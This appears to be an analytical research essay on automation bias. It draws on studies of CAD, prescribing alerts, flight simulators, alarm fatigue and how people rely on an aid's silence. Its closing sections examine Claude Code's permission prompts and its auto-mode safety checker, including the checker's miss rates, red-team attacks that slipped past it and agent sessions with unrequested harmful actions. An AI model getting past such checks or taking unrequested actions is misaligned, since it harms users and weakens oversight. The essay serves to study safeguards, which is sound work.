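The readers with the tool also had some reason to feel reassured. They had used it in an earlier trial, where it left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases. Nobody told them it would do worse this time. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

Another CAD study, reported in Patient Care Online's *Mammograms Meaning Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, found a smaller effect. Radiologists identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without the tool and 30.1% with it. The tool barely helped with marked cancers, of which they identified 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. If the tool raises detection by 0.4 points for marked cancers and lowers it by 7.3 points for unmarked ones, it has to mark about 95% of cancers to break even. This threshold is much higher than the 41% for prescribing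 because these radiologists already found most of the cancers that the tool marked.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from several fields in *Automation bias* (2012), a systematic review. Where they could pool results, wrong advice from a clinical decision support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. That average covers all kinds of wrong advice, including false warnings. In Lyell's experiment, the risk of missing an error rose by 58%, from 49.1% to 77.8%, when the system was silent.

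### Readers working with current AI

Newer systems often classify the whole image as well as marking suspicious areas. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had made up the AI results, and they labelled four X-rays that showed lung cancer as "Normal".

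Without AI, the radiologists failed to request a follow-up scan for 2.7% of these cancers. When the program wrongly labeled the X-rays "Normal", they failed to request one for 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how it presented its results. The 20.7% came from a version that drew boxes around suspicious areas on the X-rays it called abnormal, but the radiologists always used this version last, so practice may have helped. Each percentage is based on five radiologists and four cases, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. A "Normal" label is also a stronger reassurance than a missing mark.

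A commercial system produced a more mixed result in a larger set of mammograms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Radiologists read them without AI and, six weeks later, with it. They detected 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%.

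In individual readings, before any discussion, radiologists dropped an earlier suspicion 168 times after seeing the AI's results and added a new one only six times. About two-thirds of the dropped suspicions had been false alarms. Readers who followed the AI's low scores therefore avoided many unnecessary recalls, but they also dismissed real cancers they had suspected, most often when the signs were subtle. Half of the women in the study had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, so the results don't show how avoided recalls would compare with missed cancers in a clinic.

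One remedy is for the system to show users when it is offering no opinion. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. In one version, the AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it "defers to you". Before starting, clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient.

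Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 31% of decisions without AI and in 42% when the AI deferred, openly withholding a prediction that would have been wrong. The figure was 41% in another group that saw the wrong predictions. Withholding them kept unnecessary treatment close to its level without AI, but clinicians missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions.

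The effect was much larger among clinicians who had not used such tools before. Their missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points, compared with two among experienced users. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Medical training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and ten among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

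Experience in the task itself partly protects people against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Silence may mislead experts less than a wrong suggestion does, because it gives them no answer to copy.

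### Small effects and contrary results

Some radiologists catch most of what an AI misses. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, AI services missed 45 haemorrhages, while radiologists with access to the AI's results missed only 12 on the same scans. The radiologists therefore caught at least 33 (73%) of the haemorrhages the AI missed. The study had no group working without AI, and such a group might have missed even fewer. But the aided radiologists missed only about 1% of all haemorrhages, so access to the AI could have raised their miss rate by at most about one percentage point.

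*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) did include the unaided comparison and found almost no harm. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy fell with AI in only 0.6% of observations. In 93 observations, a pathologist's diagnosis matched a wrong one from the AI, but in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without it. Attributing all 93 to the AI would have overstated its influence almost eightfold. These errors involved diagnoses the AI proposed, so the study provides less evidence about findings on which an AI is silent.

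People can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Most of this difference came from removing the AI's false alarms. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in 20 of 52 cases. Scepticism towards flags helped much less with cancers that nobody had flagged, though some of the 32 that both readers missed may have been too faint for any reader to see.

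All these comparisons depend on knowing which findings were real. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much results can change with the labels used to score them. Fifty-one high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Scored against the labels in a public database, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of radiologists then graded the same images and found 23 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

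The AI had learned from the same database, so if a label wrongly called a knee healthy, the AI was likely to agree. A student who accepted its silence would then be marked right, and one who spotted the disease would be marked wrong. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the AI's positive or negative verdicts depended on how Baltay and colleagues treated the ambiguous knees. The panel's own members often disagreed, so its grades are an alternative standard but not a final one. The problem is smaller in studies that confirm cancers by biopsy, as most of the mammography studies did.

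An AI can increase the total number of lesions found even if the human finds none that the AI missed. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* examined video from a swallowed camera. Of 1,550 lesions, readers missed 211 without AI and only 18 with it. Yet every lesion that readers recorded with AI was one that the AI had flagged. They may have had little chance to find others if they looked mainly at the flagged images, so the result could reflect the working procedure more than misplaced trust. A comparison of totals, like the one in the Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, would count this as a clear success. But readers working this way can't be counted on to notice what the AI misses, although they can reject its false alarms.

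## Why do people check less when a system is watching?

People may miss the extra errors because they stop looking for them. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) tested this explanation in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, using data from the prescribing experiment, whose software had logged each time a student opened the built-in drug reference. They left out the scenarios with interruptions, so their error rates differ slightly from those of the full experiment.

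| | No alert system | Alert on the real error | No alert on the real error, false alert on a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened the dangerous medicine's page** | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| **Missed the error after opening the page** | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| **Missed the error without opening the page** | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Students opened the dangerous medicine's page about as often with a correct alert as with no alert system. When the system missed that medicine and flagged a safe one, they opened the dangerous medicine's page 15.4% of the time and the safe one's page 48.9% of the time. The alert seems to have led them to check the flagged medicine more and the others less.

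The students also spent less time checking. In scenarios where a student opened at least one page, reading the reference took up 34% of the task time without an alert system, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when they were right.

Unopened pages explain only part of the extra misses. Students missed 47.1% of errors with no alert system and 77.1% when the system failed to flag the error, a rise of 30 percentage points. If they had opened the right page only 15.4% of the time but otherwise done as well as they did with no system, they would have missed about 54% of errors, which accounts for 7 of the 30 points. (The same calculation using the miss rates with the silent system gives 12 points.) Most of the rise came from students who looked up equally little in both conditions but caught fewer errors when the alert system was on. Students who never opened the page caught 42.5% of the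 errors without alerts, presumably from what they already knew, but only 17.2% with the silent system. They may have thought less about each medicine as well as looking up fewer of them, or the false alert may have convinced them that they had found the problem.

Lyell and colleagues controlled which scenarios had alerts, so the alerts caused the change in checking. They think it very likely that checking less caused more errors, but the experiment did not test that directly. Students chose whether to open a page, and those who did may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with.

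### Too much to do, or too little?

The prescribing experiment gives little support to the idea that people skip checks because they are overloaded. In a separate analysis of the same students, Lyell's team found that those who missed errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. When the lists of medicines were longer, students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference (19.5%, down from 33.6%), but they did not miss a larger share of the unflagged errors (75.0%, compared with 79.2% on short lists).

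Not checking could have caused the low mental load, since a student who opens no pages has less to think about. The finding therefore counts against the idea that the task overwhelmed the students, but it doesn't show that an easy task makes people careless. The students also had no time limit and no other duties, so the experiment could not have detected whether people skip checks for lack of time, as a doctor on a busy ward might.

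Having other duties made a large difference in an earlier experiment. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes 40 people using a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

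After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. They were evidently able to spot the failures, but missed them when they had other tasks.

### Learned trust

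The usual explanation is that people learn to trust a system that behaves consistently and then watch it less. The difference took 20 minutes to appear, which fits this explanation because trust based on experience takes time to form. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe the same pattern in medicine in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. They say people are least likely to catch a decision support system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

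Trust is harder to separate from other causes than this suggests. The constant group in the flight simulator included people whose automation was constantly poor, so the comparison is better evidence about consistency than about high reliability. Automation that regularly drops to low reliability might also keep people alert by giving them a burst of failures to catch, however much they trust it.

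People's beliefs about a system can also differ from how they act. In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator, students underestimated the monitor but still missed many of the events it failed to announce. If trust explains their behaviour, that trust is more like a habit of waiting for the announcement than a belief that the monitor would catch everything.

### Faults that seldom appear

People also miss rare things more often than common ones, even without automation. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, searchers went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30% (recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers (*Reducing the low-prevalence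 effect with probe trials*, 2026).

The more faults an alert system catches, the rarer faults are among the tasks it doesn't flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the system flagged 60% of faults, and 2.3% of the silent tasks were faulty. If it flagged 95% of faults, only about 0.3% of the silent tasks would be faulty, and an overseer who read through them would come across a fault about once in 340 tasks.

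A particular kind of fault can be rare even where faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players had to spot 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

One explanation is that people give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of these misses to incomplete searches, in which the person answers "nothing there" before looking at the target. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

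Their own experiments suggest that expectation matters too. Students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained one and told the students afterwards where it was. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that the added displays drew people's eyes more readily to shapes resembling the target they had recently been seeing, but did not make them inspect more items. The benefit depended on how often the added displays contained that same target. People who have recently seen one kind of fault may therefore get better at finding that kind without searching more carefully for others.

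Some laboratory misses may result from haste, since searchers who can correct their last answer can catch some of their own mistakes. Rarity also cannot explain the prescribing results, because every list contained exactly one dangerous medicine whether or not the alert system was on. It is a more plausible explanation for the results of Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator study, where only six events in 100 went unannounced.

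### Looking without seeing

Some people look at the right information and still miss the problem. In 37 scenarios in the prescribing experiment, students opened the page that would have revealed an unflagged error, but they missed the error in 17 of them. Students also followed false alerts in 45.9% of the cases where they had opened the page that contradicted the alert.

Lyell and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, who suggested that people relying on automation put less mental effort into the information in front of them, so they open the page but do not process it well enough to notice the conflict. The lower mental load among students who missed errors fits this account. Students who followed false alerts showed no such difference in load, which the theory does not obviously explain.

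The prescribing data are weak evidence that automation causes looking without seeing. Students with no alert system also missed 35.4% of errors after opening the right page. The figure was about 11 points higher with the silent system, but it was based on only 37 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. The software also recorded only which page was open and for how long, so the log would look the same whether a student scrolled past the warning, read it without realising that it applied to the patient, or wasn't paying attention.

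Radiologists have the same difficulty without any computer aid. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked at more than a third of the cancers they missed. In the other cases, up to two-thirds of the total, their eyes had reached the area around the cancer. An organisation that counts a file as checked because its overseer opened it will therefore overestimate how much is being checked.

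### Leaving it to the system

People sometimes put in less effort in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. An overseer might similarly treat an alert system as a teammate and leave part of the job to it. Challen and colleagues suggest that clinicians who accept a system's guidance may be handing it responsibility for the decision. They add that the effect is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case as normal.

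That claim comes from a review of safety problems, and the experiments described so far do not separate the effect of shared responsibility from that of trust. People check less if they think the system is good at the task or if they think the task is the system's job. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter could keep the system's error rate the same and change only who is held responsible for a missed error.

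Two results count against a simple version of the idea that sharing work makes people careless. When the AI in the study by Jabbour and colleagues openly deferred to clinicians, they had little reason to think it was sharing the work, but they still missed more needed treatments than clinicians working without AI. In the breast screening study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists corrected a mistaken first reading more often when it came from an AI than when it came from another radiologist. So even if sharing work makes people careless, sharing it with an AI is not always worse than sharing it with a colleague.

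Evidence on pairs of human searchers is also mixed. Becker and colleagues note that a second person reduced the low-prevalence effect in some studies but not in others.

### Is it complacency?

Researchers and accident investigators often call reduced checking "complacency". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word in 2000. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in the system's design. Someone watching five instruments can't look at all of them at once. Even if they divide their attention perfectly, they will sometimes be looking at the fuel gauge when the engine light fails, so missing a signal doesn't prove they were careless.

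The word "complacency" also explains little. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and classified 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done the same earlier that day without trouble. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work the article discusses, would ask whether the team failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. "Complacency" covers both cases, though they call for different remedies.

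Moray and Inagaki's objection leads to a stricter test, which compares how often people look with how often they ought to. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor performance.

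The model also implies that people should divide their attention the same way however reliable the automation is, which can hold only under particular assumptions about the downsides of checking and of not checking. Under the threshold rule for checking, an overseer should check a more reliable system less often, because a lower chance of a fault makes each check less worthwhile.

### Telling economy from bias

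People can be using their attention sensibly even when their miss rate rises. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, someone who searches 1,000 displays misses 35 of the 500 targets when half the displays contain one, but only three of the ten targets when 1% do. Searching less carefully when targets are rare adds few misses and saves a lot of time. Whether the time saved is worth the extra misses depends on how much harm a miss does, which is far greater for a bomb in a suitcase than for a letter on a screen.

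Checking less is a bias when the risk of missing a fault justifies the effort of checking more. In the prescribing experiment, when an alert appeared, it was right in half of the scenarios. On a list of three medicines, each of the two without an alert therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of being the dangerous one. On a list of eight, the chance was about one in 14. Students typically finished a short list in under three minutes, so looking up one more medicine would not have taken long. Skipping that check would be hard to defend if a doctor were treating a real patient and the error could be lethal.

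The students did not know these odds, though. They were told to act as if there were a patient, but missing an error had no consequences for them and looking things up took effort. Their behaviour may have been sensible in the experiment but a poor guide to what they would do on a ward.

It is harder to judge whether the students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator were biased. They expected the monitor to miss about 19% of events, which gave them a strong reason to watch the gauges. But watching the gauges took attention away from the joystick tracking task, so calling them biased would require knowing how much a missed event mattered compared with poor tracking.

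A better test would change how useful or slow checks are and see whether people respond. People who skip checks because they judge that checking isn't worth the effort should check more when faults become more common or more harmful, and less when checks become slower. A reminder changes none of these things, so it should have little effect on these people, but it should help those who merely forget. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which prompting people to verify did not reduce automation bias. That result fits a judgment about effort better than forgetfulness, although people may also learn to ignore prompts.

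Even when skipping a check makes sense for the person doing it, the result can be too little checking, because the person who saves the effort is often not the one who suffers the loss. A developer might save an hour by not reading an agent's changes, while the harm from a missed defect may fall mainly on customers. Accepting the work unread could be the right decision given only the developer's own time and losses, but still be under-intervention by the threshold rule, which counts the whole loss.

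## How do false alarms change the meaning of silence?

Many detectors score each case by how suspicious it looks and raise a flag only when the score passes a threshold the designer chose. Some faults therefore raise suspicion but pass without a flag because they score too low. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so silence becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

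Take the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 50 of them faulty, and suppose the designer raises the threshold. The new numbers are also invented.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty tasks flagged** | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| **Sound tasks flagged** | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| **Chance that a flagged task is faulty** | 24% | 51% |
| **Chance that a silent task is faulty** | 2.3% | 3.1% |

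A flag is now stronger evidence of a fault, but silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Of the 86 tasks that lost their flag, 10 (about 12%) are faulty, compared with 2.3% of the tasks that were already unflagged. An overseer would benefit from checking those 86 first, but can't identify them unless the system shows its scores.

Raising the alarm threshold on the same detector reduces false alarms but increases misses. A better detector could reduce both. An overseer who notices only that false alarms have become rarer can't tell whether the detector improved or the threshold rose, because any extra misses stay hidden.

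Raising the threshold can still help if it makes people take the flags more seriously. Suppose a system flags 90% of faults but raises so many false alarms that the overseer properly considers only half of its flags. Then 45% of the faults get proper attention. If a stricter system flags 70% of faults and the overseer properly considers 80% of its flags, 56% of the faults get proper attention. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to false alarms, and medicine has the most data on that.

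### How often do prescribers override alerts?

Prescribing software often warns doctors that two medicines could interact dangerously, and doctors override most of these warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%. Overrides remained common even after software changes greatly reduced the number of alerts.

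Overriding an alert is often the right decision, for example when the doctor already knows about the interaction and has planned for it. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so a high override rate alone is poor evidence of harm. Only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

Override rates also depend on how researchers count. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had measured the same alerts in two ways. When researchers counted only clicks on the alert, prescribers accepted 26%, 40% and 18% of the advice. When they also searched patients' records for later corrections, the figures rose to 41%, 66% and 47%. Some doctors had evidently dismissed the warning and then changed the prescription.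 The higher figures may overstate acceptance, because a doctor might have made the same change without an alert. Stated intentions are also unreliable. In one study that Hussain and colleagues cite, prescribers overrode alerts and promised to monitor the patient, but researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

None of these figures measures alert fatigue directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should show up as similarly high override rates for every type of alert. If doctors mostly override one type, they may be misjudging that particular risk, or the alert may explain it badly. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in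 appropriate responses from an established baseline, after ruling out other causes.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 narrowly targeted alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had been prescribed this kind of painkiller before, but about 4% of the others. That pattern looks more like judgment about particular patients than growing fatigue, although the steady rate doesn't rule out fatigue that set in before 2020.

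In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, junior doctors described something like fatigue. They recalled failing to notice alerts or reading them superficially. Some had seen patients miss doses or receive prescriptions for medicines they were allergic to. These are recollections, so they can't show how often fatigue causes such errors.

People who tire of false alarms sometimes switch the system off. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash that investigators linked to alarm fatigue, because control tower staff had disabled a minimum safe altitude alarm that often sounded for no reason. A disabled alarm's silence carries no information, but it may still reassure anyone who doesn't know the alarm is off.

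### What have redesigns achieved?

The usual design, a pop-up that interrupts the prescriber, performs worst. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that had searched patients' records for changes. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Several popular pop-up features made no clear difference, including ranking alerts by severity, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for each override.

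Only one change seemed to help: sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber. Only four of the 22 studies tested this, so the evidence is thin. Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors find advice from a colleague more polite than a pop-up, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings. If pharmacists do filter warnings, a doctor who hears nothing is relying on the pharmacist's judgment as well as on the software.

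Another approach is to show fewer alerts. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only of drug interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses. Some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all, since four units had not used them before.

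The trial measured only the high-risk combinations, for which the new system still gave alerts. It is good evidence that doctors can respond well to a short list of relevant warnings, but it can't show whether combinations that no longer triggered an alert harmed patients. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more specific could produce "dangerous false negatives". To find them, a trial would have to count prescribing errors that the removed alerts would have flagged.

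### Do false alarms make people rely less on silence?

In principle, false alarms should affect only compliance. If a fire alarm often sounds without a fire but has never missed one, people have reason to doubt it when it rings but not when it is quiet. Misses should affect only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that called out failures:

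- The perfect aid made no errors.
- The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms in the 40 trials without a failure.
- The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The experimenters told students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid could therefore have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. To see whether they did, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the part of each trial before any failure or alert. Average error was 243 in this group and between 98 and 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The false-alarm group also tracked worse than the perfect-aid group in trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent. The students apparently tracked worse because they were still checking the gauge.

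The false alarms changed where students looked much more than what they answered. When there was no failure and the aid was silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid correctly reported no failure 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid. The first group may have checked the gauge because they distrusted the silence. But Dixon and colleagues also suggest that frequent alerts may have distracted them, or that they were looking ahead to judge the next alert faster.

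Misses, by contrast, had no detectable effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its correct alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, which shows that people don't inevitably accept silence. These students knew their aid missed failures, and it did so in 32 trials, whereas the monitor in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator missed only six events.

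One explanation for this asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A later experiment made the two equally noticeable by telling participants after every trial whether they had been right. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image, either a red signal indicated that the digit was there or a green signal indicated that it was not.

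The green signal was right 90% of the time for two of the groups, which differed only in how often the red signal was right (95% of the time for one and 75% for the other). Students relied on the green signal when the red one was right 95% of the time. When the red one was right only 75% of the time, their reliance on green was not measurably different from zero, although green was just as accurate. False alarms had made these students discount good evidence that nothing was there. In two other groups, changing the accuracy of the green signal had no significant effect on compliance with the red one, but with about 15 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

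Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, also made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. Compliance was higher when the aid was prone to misses, and reliance was higher when it was prone to false alarms. False alarms therefore did more to reduce compliance, and misses did more to reduce reliance, as logic would predict.

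This result is compatible with the other two. It comes from comparing the two faulty aids, so it shows only which error reduces reliance more. Testing whether false alarms reduce reliance at all requires a comparison with an aid that rarely gives them. False alarms could reduce reliance somewhat even if misses reduce it more.

*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) reports that the faulty aids in the drone experiment were right 70% of the time, and that people's trust fell by similar amounts whichever kind of error an aid made. Differences in trust helped explain how much people complied but not how much they relied on silence, so asking users whether they trust a system may be a poor way to find out whether they check its unflagged work. Yamani considers an error rate of about 30% unrealistically high, a criticism that applies even more to the aids Dixon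 and colleagues used.

Raising the threshold makes silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the system misses more faults. These experiments suggest that it may also lead people to rely on silence more, because they hear fewer false alarms. The extra misses should eventually make people more cautious, as they did in the laboratory, but only if somebody finds those misses and tells them.

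### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Permission prompts from AI agents can resemble overridden alerts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

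Users would be right to approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that they had stopped reading. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. This suggests that they could be critical when a question seemed worth their time, though people also reject plans out of personal preference, and few have preferences about routine commands.

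Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Like the staff in the control tower, these users had disabled alarms they didn't want.

To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated checker given the same commands stopped 937 (89%).

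The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. The drop fits alert fatigue, but it could also be partly because testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

At this level of attention, human review would have added little to the checker. The testers stopped six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. If their misses had been independent of the checker's, they would have stopped about 16.

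Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want the checker to outperform the testers. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. The August report gives no false alarm rate for either the checker or the testers, and a checker that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these doubts are unlikely to reverse it for inattentive users, but they leave open how a careful developer would compare with the checker.

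Another comparison in the August report is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The analysis also excluded unflagged sessions, which are the only ones that would contain harm missed by both the checker and the safety systems.

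### Replacing prompts with silence

The checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Safe-looking actions now go ahead without a prompt, and the checker blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

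The checker that Anthropic described in March has two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length about the blocked actions and lets some of them through. It doesn't review the actions that the first stage allowed, so it can only remove flags. Adding the second stage therefore has the same kind of effect as raising the threshold for flagging.

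| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rate** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Miss rate on real cases** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Multiplier for the odds of a dangerous action after silence** | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The multiplier, which is the miss rate divided by one minus the false alarm rate, becomes about 2.4 times as large. The checker's silence is still good evidence, since it cuts the odds of a dangerous action to roughly a sixth of what they were, but it is weaker than silence from the first stage alone.

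Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose, for illustration, that ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. On average, the first stage alone would block about 849 safe actions and let 0.7 dangerous ones through, while both stages together would block 40 safe actions and let 1.7 dangerous ones through. The second stage would therefore prevent about 800 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it let through. A user who had to review all 849 false alarms might well start approving them by reflex, as the testers did, and then miss more dangerous actions than the second stage does.

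The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 real cases. A rate of 17% is about nine of the 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases were also all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the checker may do worse on those. In a larger test, with 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the organisation, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

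A better detector can miss fewer attacks without raising more false alarms, and Anthropic has tried to build one. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about the environment it was protecting. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Without a matching false alarm rate, it is unclear how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from blocking more actions.

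The change also affects what a user can learn from watching. Before, actions that required permission could not run without a prompt, so the absence of a prompt was strong evidence that no such action had taken place. The user learned almost nothing from the prompts themselves and had to detect problems without help. Now the checker detects most problems, and the user mostly sees silence. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, the checker blocked something in only about 10% of sessions.

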